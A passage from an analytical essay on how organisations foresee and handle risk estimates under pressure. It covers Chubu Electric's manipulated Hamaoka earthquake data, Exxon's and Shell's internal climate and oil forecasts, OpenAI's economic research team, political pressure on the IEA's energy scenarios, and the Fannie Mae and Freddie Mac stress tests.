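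Nobody has published the results that the honest procedure would have given, and Chubu acknowledged in March that it had not worked out how the selection affected the results. The evidence of intent is far stronger at Hamaoka than at Fukushima, but the size of the error there is unknown. It could be large or, in some cases, close to zero.

### Warnings inside the company and a tip from outside

Some of Chubu's engineers objected to this. In August 2018, somebody in the nuclear civil engineering department pointed out that the documents for the regulator did not explain how the company chose its waves. Others repeatedly questioned the second practice and argued that the documents should describe what the engineers really did, but nobody changed them. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), senior management dismissed whistleblowers'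 concerns in 2019 and 2021.

The department also left auditors little evidence to examine. It had no written plan for setting the design earthquake, gave its contractor instructions in meetings and emails, and let a few people choose the waves without recording their reasons. The company treated the design earthquake as an input to design work rather than part of it, so its usual design controls did not apply. These gaps may have been due to carelessness, but they helped the people who had something to hide.

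In February 2025 an outside informant alerted the Authority through a legal channel for whistleblowers. The Authority normally publishes its dealings with power companies but kept this case quiet, partly to protect the informant, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. It began questioning Chubu in May. The department told the president that it could answer on technical grounds, and tried for months to do so. Some employees overwrote data to hide the selection, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. At the fourth meeting, in October, the officials asked for the contractor's original reports. Within a month the department admitted to the company's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation, and Chubu made the case public on 5 January 2026.

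The Authority had reviewed Chubu's earthquake calculations for about eight years before approving them, and the manipulation came to light soon after it asked for the underlying records. Repeating a sample of their measurements exposed the auditors in Gujarat in much the same way. Even so, in November 2026 the Authority refused a member of parliament's request to run independent calculations to prevent a repetition, according to Shimbun Akahata (2026), *Regulator Should Run Its Own Analysis*. The newspaper belongs to the member's party, the Communists, who oppose nuclear power.

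### Pressure without an order

A lower design earthquake saves money on strengthening a plant and shortens the building work, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports the panel's finding that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team for delays, and that this may have pushed the team into wrongdoing. The panel did not find that Chubu's leaders had asked for false data. According to Mynavi News' *Hamaoka Restart Application Withdrawn* (2026), the managers did not understand what the review involved, and the panel thought their targets were hard to meet through ordinary work. US Steel had a similar effect on politicians in Gary, who knew what the company wanted without being told.

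Chubu could dispute the regulator's demands openly, and had done so. It at first told the regulator that the doubtful part of A-17 was not an active fault, and gave way only in 2016. *Coverage of Nuclear Regulation Must Also Weigh the Burden on the Public*, by the columnist Ishii, is more sympathetic to the company, noting that its staff thought some of the earthquakes the regulator wanted them to plan for were unrealistic. The panel criticised Chubu but allowed that one might argue for balancing such demands against the social need for the plant. Ishii has a point, and many of the engineers may have been sincere, but they could have argued against those scenarios with the regulator instead of rearranging 19 waves.

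Chubu announced on 14 September 2026 that it would withdraw its applications, and did so on 25 September. The Authority said that no company had previously withdrawn an application because of misconduct. The president, Kingo Hayashi, and the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, left at the end of the month, although the panel had not linked either directly to the manipulation. In October the Shizuoka District Court dismissed a lawsuit that 31 people, mostly local residents, had filed fifteen years earlier to keep the plant shut. The presiding judge condemned Chubu for in effect swindling the regulator out of its approval, but reasoned that there was nothing left to forbid because the plant now had no prospect of restarting. The court therefore did not address whether the plant was safe. Jiji Press' *Hamaoka Injunction Suit Dismissed* reports that the plaintiffs plan to appeal.

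In November the industry ministry ordered Chubu to reform. The company asked Katsuno to return the equivalent of half of six months' pay and required a former head of the civil engineering department to return half of two years' salary, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December Japanese media reported that the Authority's secretariat had given the violation the most serious of four ratings. Zhang (2026) expected a penalty before the end of the year in *Data Fraud at Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"*. Hayashi had already said that Chubu would apply again once it had reformed.

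### The warnings that no inquiry examines

The water at Fukushima reached almost exactly the 15.7 metres estimated in 2008, but some of the match was luck, since the real earthquake released many times more energy than the one in the calculation. Muto, unlike anyone who reads the 2008 papers today, did not know which of the company's many worries would come true.

Inquiries are held after accidents, which adds to the problem. If fifty plants each had an alarming internal estimate of a once-in-500-years flood, and all fifty managers asked for more study, we should expect about one of those floods within ten years. An inquiry would then find that one manager had ignored an accurate warning, but nobody would investigate the other forty-nine, who had done the same thing. Even a perfect account of that manager's decision would not show whether it was unusual. The Hamaoka case avoids the problem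 of hindsight, because no earthquake has tested the plant, but it became known only because somebody talked. Companies whose employees kept quiet, or had nothing to report, are missing from the record.

A fairer comparison would include plants whose owners heeded a warning. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its reactors shut down safely, mainly because the company had built them on ground 14.8 metres above the sea. The company chose that height around 1970, when it estimated a tsunami of only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, had argued for much higher ground, citing a great tsunami in 869. One of the reactors restarted in October 2024, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

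Tohoku Electric was a private utility under the same regulator as TEPCO, and it also had to pay for its own precautions. Its choice shows that a financial interest in a low estimate does not always produce one. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to TEPCO. Onagawa lies on the Sanriku coast, where tsunamis had killed thousands of people in 1896 and 1933, so people there took the danger seriously without needing a forecast. People on Fukushima's coast had no memory of such disasters.

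The Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, is a closer comparison. TEPCO was the largest shareholder in its owner, Japan Atomic Power. After the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. An employee testified at the TEPCO executives' trial that the company had also prepared for the wave implied by the 2002 forecast, by building up an embankment and making buildings more watertight. It did this without waiting for the Society of Civil Engineers. These measures cost much less than a full sea wall, but they show that an operator with similar interests could act on the forecast.

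Japan Atomic Power had finished raising the new wall at Tokai only six months before the tsunami, which reached about 5.4 metres there. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, so water got in and stopped one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators. The other two kept running, so the plant's cooling continued. Without the tsunami, no commission would have asked who had argued for the wall.

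## Company archives: what oil companies foresaw and what they told the public

Investigators examined TEPCO's records after the Fukushima disaster, but global warming has no single accident to prompt such an inquiry. Most of what historians know about the oil companies' early understanding of it comes from old documents that journalists found or the companies released.

### Matching memos with public statements

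Researchers compare a dated internal document with what the same company told the public, investors or officials about the same question at about the same time. Suppose engineers at the imaginary coastal plant estimated a 15-metre wave in March, and in June the owner told the village that no wave could pass six metres. If the managers had read the estimate, the owner could not claim ignorance. But the managers might be new and the estimate out of date if the announcement came twenty years later, so researchers must find out who saw the document and whether the company's experts later changed their minds.

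### Exxon's projections

In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had warned its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked the accuracy of the scientists' projections. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and found 16 projections of future temperature in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

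One test compared the warming per decade in each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. A projection passed if the difference was within the 95% margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed, four forecast too little warming, and two forecast too much.

A model can fail this test with perfectly good physics if it assumes the wrong emissions. A second test therefore compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating:

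warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF, where ΔF = 5.35 ln(C₁/C₀).

ΔT is the change in temperature, and ΔF is the extra heating in watts per square metre when carbon dioxide rises from C₀ to C₁. A rise from 340 to 410 parts per million, roughly the increase between 1982 and 2019, adds about 1 watt per square metre. A model that warms by 0.5°C in response implies about 1.9°C per doubling, and researchers can compare that figure with the real climate regardless of the emissions the model assumed. Twelve of the 16 projections passed. When each graph or table is counted once, instead of each emissions scenario, ten of 12 passed the first test and nine of 12 passed the second. The study's headline finding that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate comes from these counts.

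A projection with a wide margin of error passes such tests more easily, so Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no change in temperature scores zero. If the world warms by 0.19°C per decade, a projection of 0.15°C is off by about a fifth as much as a projection of no change, so it scores about 79%. The company's projections averaged 67%, against 69% for 18 academic and government projections from the same era. On the simpler of the two measures, the three projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, greatly overestimated the warming.

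Exxon therefore knew about as much as governments and universities did, and it had paid for the research itself. This fits poorly with Shavell's model, which predicts that a firm will not fund research into damage far beyond what it could ever pay for. But one company over a few years is a small exception, and the research measured warming rather than the cost of the damage. Exxon also had a commercial reason to do the research, since a company planning decades ahead would want to know whether governments might one day restrict its product. One of the best-known projections, from a 1982 briefing, apparently came from the corporate planning department's technology forecasts.

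### What Exxon told the public

Exxon marked the 1982 briefing as proprietary and circulated it widely among its managers. The briefing's projection implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, the chief executive of ExxonMobil (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999), said that nobody really knew the difference between those two levels because the models were not good enough. The statements are 33 years apart, so the comparison is weak on its own.

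In ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, Exxon estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. The middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2003 one of the company's scientists co-wrote a paper projecting further warming from emissions. A year later, the company said that uncertainties still limited its ability to judge the human role.

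Real uncertainty could explain some of this caution, but the company's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. The average of the company's projections had a margin of error of 21%, not much wider than the 16% for the academic ones. A 1988 internal memo is stronger evidence of intent because it concerns what the company should say. It proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

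Company scientists had also estimated how much carbon the world could still burn. Five studies from 1982 to 2005 implied a limit of 251 to 716 billion tonnes between 2015 and 2100 if warming was to stay near 2°C. More recent estimates range from 442 to 651 billion. Such a limit could leave some oil reserves worthless, and Supran and colleagues know of no case in which the company told its investors this.

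### The company's reply and the choice of documents

ExxonMobil answered that its understanding of climate science had developed along with that of the wider scientific community, according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. This is close to what the study found. But the answer also makes the company's public statements harder to defend, since the wider scientific community had detected a human effect on the climate by 2000. In 2019 a New York judge cleared ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, but the case did not depend on what the company had told the public about the science.

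ExxonMobil had accused journalists of cherry-picking and published a set of documents so that people could read them in full. Supran and colleagues used that set and two outside collections, and took nearly all the scientific papers from the company's own list. Unreleased memos could still contain many inaccurate forecasts, which would make the accuracy figures too high. However, a memo predicting little or no warming would help ExxonMobil in the dozens of lawsuits against it, so the company has had a strong reason to publish any it has.

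The researchers have interests too. Supran and Oreskes had advised on some of those lawsuits and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study, as Supran and colleagues disclosed. But their calculations are unusually easy to check because both the documents and the temperature records are public.

Two other objections are stronger. Some of the advertisements and speeches that critics quote came from Mobil before the merger, and Mobil's public statements are not evidence of whether Exxon's managers were honest. Exxon's scientists also published much of their research in journals and worked openly with universities, so it is wrong to call the research secret. The discrepancy is that Exxon told the public something different from what it told scientists and its own managers.

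The company archives offer the least evidence on whether governments would have acted if oil companies had not encouraged doubt about climate science. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from emissions limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators who accepted the science could have voted that way to protect American jobs. Public doubt may have made the vote easier, but Exxon's memos cannot show by how much.

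### Shell before the oil shock

Shell's archives concern a danger that the company wanted governments to notice. In the 1960s its planning department relied on a computer model whose five-year forecasts predicted steady growth. Pierre Wack, a planner from Shell's French company, and his colleague Ted Newland joined an exercise at Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute in 1967 to test whether growth could continue until 2000. In *Ghost in a Shell*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2021) describes the two futures the exercise produced. In the "Belle Epoque", raw materials stayed plentiful and multinational companies came to dominate world trade. In the "world of internal contradictions", oil-producing countries restricted supply, Western governments took control of the market, and the great oil companies declined as the coal companies had before them.

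In 1971 Wack's group began a new set of scenarios, called the Rapids, about producers and governments disrupting the flow of oil. Shell (2024), in a book celebrating its scenarios, credits Wack with urging executives to stop believing that the oil supply was infinite. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Wack later claimed that the Rapids had allowed Shell to foresee the rise.

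Wack's warnings can hardly explain Shell's profits if senior managers largely dismissed them, as they did in the story that made scenario planning famous. In the version retold by Mind Tools, a training firm, Shell then rose from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second within a year. High prices brought spectacular profits to oil companies in general, which Shell's planners later called the "OPEC gift", after the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. Shell was also not the only company to foresee trouble, since a BP study had predicted that the producers might restrict supply.

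The scenarios had more visible effects on Shell's planning. Shell concluded from the 1967 exercise that it had to cultivate governments much more carefully. After the Rapids, the planners sent questions about the future to every regional manager, and from 1974 they interviewed managers systematically to turn their attention from lost concessions to new areas for exploration. The planners also looked for divisions inside OPEC that Shell could exploit, and judged Africa more promising for exploration than the Middle East.

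### Scenarios written to persuade

Andersson argues that Shell's scenarios were also meant to influence how others saw the future of oil. Shell passed the first ones to officials in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC. In the 1980s the planners hoped to get the managers of the Gulf states' oil companies to write scenarios with Shell. The scenarios repeatedly contrasted a prosperous world of open markets and multinational companies with a declining one run by the state.

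Shell's two futures leave out some obvious possibilities, such as a prosperous country whose government deliberately restricts oil. An official who accepted them as the only possible futures would have found it hard to argue for regulation, even if every fact in them was correct.

Shell's staff sometimes described persuasion openly. In a 1979 planning document, they advised the company to involve local people early in large projects so that those people would feel they were creating their own future. They acknowledged that some local people might find this manipulative. Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, two of whom worked for Shell, wrote in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) that "anticipating and shaping the future" was critical to a firm's success.

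Andersson has good evidence of what the planners intended but little evidence of whether they succeeded. The archive consists of Wack's papers, many of them undated and without a named author, so it is often unclear whether a document became company policy. She also had to rely on the company's official history for the scenarios that Shell gave to British and American officials, because the document is missing from the archive. Those governments had their own reasons to worry about OPEC. President Nixon acknowledged a coming fuel shortage in 1972, and he could know that American imports were rising without Shell's help.

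Shell gained from the alarm, because governments that feared OPEC were more likely to treat the oil companies as allies. Shell therefore had a motive to exaggerate the risk, but there is little sign that it did, since the embargo was at least as disruptive as the scenarios had suggested.

### Shell on the climate

For most of this period the scenario papers hardly mention the effects of burning oil on the atmosphere. Andersson says they don't show whether Shell dismissed early warnings of climate change. In 1988 a confidential company report described profound disturbances that the greenhouse effect might cause. It accepted that the industry had a role in dealing with them but argued that only governments could tackle the main issues. It also noted the risk to Shell's reputation. The report is missing from the scenario archive, and the planners seem to have restricted who could discuss the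 subject.

Shell's public position was less consistent than Exxon's. In 1991 it warned plainly of rising seas and extreme weather in an educational film. Yet until 1998 its American company belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that cast doubt on climate science and lobbied against limits on emissions. In an internal scenario from that year, Shell imagined violent storms striking the American east coast in 2010, after which campaigners sued fossil fuel companies for ignoring their own scientists.

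Shell later included climate change in its published scenarios. In 2008 it released two energy scenarios to 2050. In one, governments scrambled for fuel and postponed action on emissions. In the other, which Shell said it preferred, they acted earlier. Shell was still updating these scenarios in 2011, as *Thinking long-term* (Millett, 2011) noted. In Sky, a scenario Shell published in 2018, the world kept warming well below 2°C and the energy system reached net zero emissions in 2070, but people continued to burn a great deal of oil and gas for decades, with thousands of carbon-capture plants in operation.

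Shell's Sky scenario described the danger honestly but relied on a remedy that suited an oil company. Shell rightly told investors that the scenario was not its business plan, so publishing it did not commit the company to anything. The International Energy Agency's energy scenarios carry more weight with governments.

### Foresight, silence and doubt

A company can predict a danger well and still work to keep public institutions from acting on it. Failing to see the danger is a different problem, though either can leave it off a risk register. The internet provider that would not dwell on the "Gruel" scenario failed to see its danger. The Fukushima managers who regarded a 15.7-metre wave as hypothetical are probably closer to the internet provider's case than to Exxon's, although they had seen the figure.

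Exxon is the clearest case of a company that foresaw warming in private and cast doubt on it in public. Its early memos discuss warming calmly and in numbers, as Shavell's model predicts, rather than with the avoidance Bénabou described. This may not be true of every later executive. Raymond and Tillerson spoke decades after most of the memos, and people can come to believe what their employer has said in public for years. The evidence against the company is stronger than the evidence about what either man privately believed.

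Shell foresaw problems with oil supply and warned the public about them, because the warning served its interests. Its record on climate is mixed. It foresaw the danger by 1988 but kept its report confidential, then issued a warning to schools while its American company helped fund efforts to cast doubt on climate science. Both companies had adequate science, so more research would not have solved the problem. A duty to disclose internal forecasts might have helped, but it could also have discouraged the companies from making them, as the theory of strategic ignorance predicts.

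### OpenAI's economists

A more recent dispute concerns research on the economic damage that artificial intelligence might do, such as lost jobs. In December 2025 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had become more guarded about publishing such research. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Cunningham now evaluates AI systems at the non-profit METR, and METR's *Tom Cunningham* confirms his earlier job at OpenAI.

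The team's place in the company gives some reason for concern. In 2024, OpenAI broke up the policy group that had housed the team and moved it under a new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji (Fortune, 2024). Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a specialist in managing political damage, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. An economist in that position could expect an alarming paper to be unwelcome without anyone saying so, much as politicians in Gary anticipated US Steel's reaction.

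Miles Brundage, who had led that policy group, left at about the same time. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he listed the freedom to publish as one of several reasons and called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. Gizmodo presents limits on publishing as the reason he left.

OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", so people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. His message could be a call to offer remedies along with bad news, or a reason to hold the bad news back until a remedy is ready.

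OpenAI has since published a lot about jobs. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (April 2026) sorted 921 American occupations, covering 148 million jobs, by whether they faced automation, reorganisation, growth or little change, and argued that the early evidence did not show a simple pattern of job losses. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (September 2026) suggested that jobs could broaden as people took on new tasks. In November, *Work at the Frontier*, written with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Yang reported in *Will AI Cause Unemployment?* that Chatterji told a 2026 European Central Bank forum in Sintra that the feared mass job losses had not happened.

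The April study names jobs at risk of automation, so OpenAI doesn't ban the subject. The generally hopeful tone could reflect the data, since economists outside the company also disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy. It could equally come from the kind of selection Holman and Bruner modelled. Chatterji says his team of about a dozen people choose their own problems, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed to work*. In June 2026 OpenAI also announced a programme to fund outside economists, which Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* describes as support for independent research. Its independence will depend largely on who selects the projects and whether the economists can publish without OpenAI's approval.

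Nobody has published an internal OpenAI forecast of job losses, so researchers cannot yet compare such a forecast with the company's public statements, as Supran and colleagues did for Exxon. The departures show that some staff objected to the limits on their work. A dated draft that predicted heavy job losses, with a manager's reason for stopping it, would be much stronger evidence that the company privately foresaw them.

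## Official scenarios under pressure: energy outlooks and bank stress tests

Nobody had to act on Shell's scenarios, but official scenarios are harder to ignore. Ministries and oil investors plan around those of the International Energy Agency (IEA), and large American banks must hold enough capital to survive the Federal Reserve's. Both institutions have recently changed their scenarios, or how they produce them, after powerful critics demanded it.

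### Three futures for oil

Industrial countries set up the IEA after the 1973 oil crisis to coordinate their response to cuts in supply. Each autumn it publishes the World Energy Outlook, which contains several scenarios that it insists are not forecasts. All start from the same data and assume the same growth in population and income, according to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). They differ in what governments do and how fast new technology spreads.

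In the Current Policies scenario, governments keep existing laws and add no new ones. Stated Policies also includes measures that have been formally proposed or set out in official strategies, if the agency judges that governments can realistically carry them out. It does not assume that countries meet their climate pledges. For Net Zero, the agency's modellers work backwards from the goal of net zero carbon emissions in 2050 to what would have to happen to reach it.

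Japan's fuel standards show how the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios differ. The standards require new cars to use about 4 litres per 100 kilometres by 2030, down from 5 in 2016, and Japan meets that target in both scenarios. After 2030, Japanese cars stay at 4 litres under Current Policies but improve to about 3 litres by 2050 under Stated Policies.

The name "Current Policies" hides a second assumption, which is that technology meets more obstacles. The world adds no more solar power each year until 2035 than it does now, about 540 gigawatts, according to IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*. Electric cars level off at around 40% of sales after 2035, whereas under Stated Policies they pass 50% by that year. The 2025 edition gave these results:

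| Scenario | World oil demand (100 million barrels a day in 2024) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | 105 million in 2035, 113 million in 2050 | 2.9°C and still rising |
| Stated Policies | Peaks at 102 million around 2030, then declines slowly | 2.5°C |
| Net Zero | Falls much faster | 1.5°C, after a peak above 1.6°C |

A company deciding whether to open an oil field that will produce for thirty years would choose differently under the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios. Under Current Policies, the world needs new projects producing 25 million barrels a day by 2035. The United States, whose government wanted the Current Policies scenario back, also has a large stake in gas, because about half the world's new capacity for exporting liquefied natural gas is being built there. Under Stated Policies, the world has 65 billion cubic metres more of this gas in 2030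 than buyers want, but under Current Policies, China and Europe take the surplus and prices stay higher.

### Out in 2020, back in 2025

The agency regularly included Current Policies in its outlook until 2020. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, an analysis for the climate publication Carbon Brief, recall that the agency dropped it then because it found such a future "difficult to imagine" in the circumstances. In 2025 the agency said it had dropped the scenario because the pandemic had thrown energy markets and policies into turmoil, which had now passed. The two explanations are not quite the same, since if cheaper clean technology made such a future hard to believe in 2020, the end of the pandemic would not make it easier to believe.

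Critics attribute the removal to politics too. The agency dropped the scenario after campaigners complained that it understated the growth of renewable energy, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years*. Republicans in Congress and some analysts came to see the IEA as an advocate for the energy transition. They could also cite the Net Zero scenario, which the agency built into its 2021 outlook after the British presidency of that year's UN climate summit asked what limiting warming to 1.5°C would require. The British government also had a stake in the answer, though it asked openly and did not threaten to leave the agency.

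The House energy and commerce committee called for the return of Current Policies in 2024. In March 2025 the agency announced, in a calendar notice that attracted little attention, that the scenario would be in that year's outlook, as Axios' *Key energy agency goes back to the future* reported. In July the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, made his threat: "we will reform the way the IEA operates or we will withdraw", as quoted in Rigzone's *USA Threatens to Abandon IEA Over Green Leaning Energy Forecasts*. He called the forecast of a peak in oil demand "total nonsense". House Republicans threatened to withhold American money, according to Sengupta and Plumer (2025), in *Will Oil Demand Peak Soon?*

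Most reports put the American share of the IEA's budget at about 14%. *US gives IEA one-year deadline to drop net zero focus* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters story, puts American dues at $6 million out of $22 million, or more than a quarter, so the two figures probably measure different things. The IEA could survive losing either share, but it would find it harder to coordinate the world's response to an oil shortage without the largest oil producer and consumer as a member.

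The scenario returned on 12 November 2025. The agency denied giving in to the United States. It said the outlook was more uncertain than before, and that it had consulted all its member governments and "they expressed their interest in multiple scenarios".

### A missing case restored, or a convenient one bought

*The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* argues that the agency corrected a mistake. Atkinson, one of its two writers, once ran the IEA's oil markets division, and Sieminski, the other, ran the American government's energy statistics office. They wrote the paper for the National Center for Energy Analytics, which had campaigned for the scenario's return. For five years, they argue, every scenario in the outlook assumed that governments would carry out at least some of their plans, so readers could not see what would happen if governments didn't. Fossil fuels' share of the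 world's primary energy had fallen only from 87% in 2010 to 80.6% in 2024, and governments were cutting subsidies for electric cars and postponing bans on petrol ones.

The agency's figures give this argument some support. Between 2024 and 2025 it raised its Stated Policies estimate of coal use in 2030 by about 6% and of gas by about 7%, and cut its estimate of American renewable capacity in 2035 by 30%. According to Reporter.gr's *IEA*, Gregory Brew of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the new view of oil reflected slow sales of electric cars in the United States and growing Asian demand for plastics and jet fuel, and did not appear to come from political pressure. Common Dreams' *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025), a statement by the campaign group Oil Change International, called the scenario obsolete and blamed American pressure for its return, but did not dispute that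 governments could backtrack on climate policy.

The case against the Current Policies scenario is that it slows the uptake of technologies that are already cheap. If it only removed unpassed laws, it would show how much those laws matter. Bousso (2025), in *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, points out that in the scenario electric cars hold at about 15% of sales in countries such as the United States and India, although batteries keep getting cheaper. He also sees a tension in the scenario, because rising petrol consumption would need new refineries, which investors will build only if oil is expensive for a long time, and expensive oil would push drivers towards electric cars. Evans and Nam list the plans that governments would have to abandon under the scenario, including the latest national electricity plans of Japan and South Korea and the emissions trading schemes that Brazil,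 Turkey and India intend to start.

Comparing Current Policies with its past versions is a partial check on its accuracy. ACCR (2025), an Australian group that advises shareholders on climate risk, found that the 2025 version has 11% less fossil energy supply up to 2040 than the 2015 version, and 8% less than the 2019 one. Governments kept passing laws, so each version became outdated in the same direction, as expected of a scenario that assumes no new laws. This makes Current Policies a poor guide to the most likely future. But it isn't a worst case either, because governments can also repeal laws, and the United States had just ended its subsidies for electric cars.

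The United States had an interest and a channel of influence, but there is no evidence of what the agency would have done otherwise. Wright's threat in July cannot have caused a decision announced in March. Earlier pressure could have, since the House committee had made its demand the year before and a hostile administration had taken office in January. Knowing what members asked for when the agency consulted them would settle much of this. American money would be a strong explanation if only the United States asked for the scenario in 2024, but a weak one if Germany and Japan asked for it. There is no public record of who asked for what, because governments do not approve the outlook line by line as they do the UN climate panel's summaries.

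The agency may also have yielded to pressure in how it ordered the scenarios. Current Policies is the first scenario the 2025 edition discusses in detail and the first in its data tables. In the 2010s it was an alternative to the agency's central scenario, the forerunner of Stated Policies, so the 2025 edition gave it more prominence than it had then. The order could be innocent, since it runs from the least ambitious policies to the most, but the agency could have chosen it after July.

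### Two headlines from one report

The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) states that the Current Policies scenario is neither a forecast nor "business as usual", since rapid change is already normal in parts of the energy system. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, said that it assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. This left readers to judge for themselves how likely each one was, as with Kahn's scenarios of nuclear war.

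Commentators disagreed about which of the IEA's scenarios was the baseline. S&P Global's *IEA sees global oil demand rising until 2050 under current policies* (2025), written for the oil trade, calls Current Policies the "base scenario", and Bousso thought it appeared to be one. Atkinson and Sieminski call it a more realistic baseline. Oil Change International calls Stated Policies the "business-as-usual scenario". The Irish Times reported that oil and gas demand would rise for 25 years unless the world changed course, while Carbon Brief's headline on the same day said that fossil-fuel use would peak before 2030 unless governments abandoned their stated policies. Both were fair accounts of the report, but the Irish Times treated Current Policies as the default and Carbon Brief treated Stated Policies as the default.

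OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, welcomed the 2025 outlook as a meeting with reality. Yet Current Policies is also the agency's most alarming scenario for the climate. Anyone who accepts 113 million barrels of oil a day as the likely future should also accept 2.9°C of warming, which is a reason to prepare for worse floods and heat. Atkinson and Sieminski treat the oil figure as a guide for investment but leave the climate models outside the scope of their project. An organisation with a stake in an official scenario can benefit from it without changing it, if readers use only the half that suits them.

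### The ultimatum and the 2026 edition

The return of the scenario did not satisfy the United States. At a ministerial meeting in Paris in February 2026, Wright praised Birol for bringing it back, but said the United States would leave the agency unless it stopped working on net zero within about a year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026). He put the chance of reaching net zero at "0.0 percent". Sophie Hermans, the Dutch minister who chaired the meeting, replied that the agency should give governments all the scenarios so they could see the consequences of their choices. For the first time since 2017, the ministers could not agree on a joint statement. The chair's summary mentioned net zero once, and Giordano (2026), in *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body’s priorities*, reported that climate change was no longer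 among the agency's main priorities.

The pressure had less effect on the scenarios themselves. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the November 2026 edition kept Current Policies, Stated Policies and Net Zero, with results similar to the previous year's. He reports that the world remains on course for at least 2.4°C of warming, while Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) gives a range of 2.5°C to 2.9°C for the scenarios based on existing or announced policies. Even under Net Zero, warming now reaches 1.7°C before it falls.

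The agency also added the Additional Response Case, which no oil producer had asked for. War had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil as a result by November. In this case, importing countries respond by switching to electricity faster. Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) reports that world oil demand then falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050. Under Stated Policies, demand in 2035 is just over 101 million barrels a day.

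The evidence suggests that American influence on the outlook was limited, with the agency including the scenario the United States wanted but keeping those it disliked. If American money had determined the contents, the agency would probably have dropped Net Zero and left out the new case. However, Wright's deadline runs until early 2027, so the 2027 edition will be a harder test of the agency's independence.

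### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Readers of the energy outlook can choose which scenario to believe, but a bank regulator usually makes that choice for banks by using one severe scenario to set how much capital each must hold.

American regulators first did this with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies with a public mission that bought home loans from lenders and guaranteed investors against default. In 1992 Congress created a small regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to test whether they could survive ten bad years. The test had to assume that borrowers would default as often as they had in the worst regional housing slump on record, counting only areas with at least 5% of the American population. OFHEO picked loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, where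 many homeowners had defaulted after the price of oil collapsed. It published the whole model and began enforcing the test in 2002.

The companies passed easily. At the end of 2007 the test required them to hold about $39 billion between them, and they had about $90 billion. The government took control of both in September 2008, and by 2012 the Treasury had put about $187 billion into them. That sum overstates the losses, because some of the money went back to the Treasury as dividends, but the test had plainly missed most of the danger.

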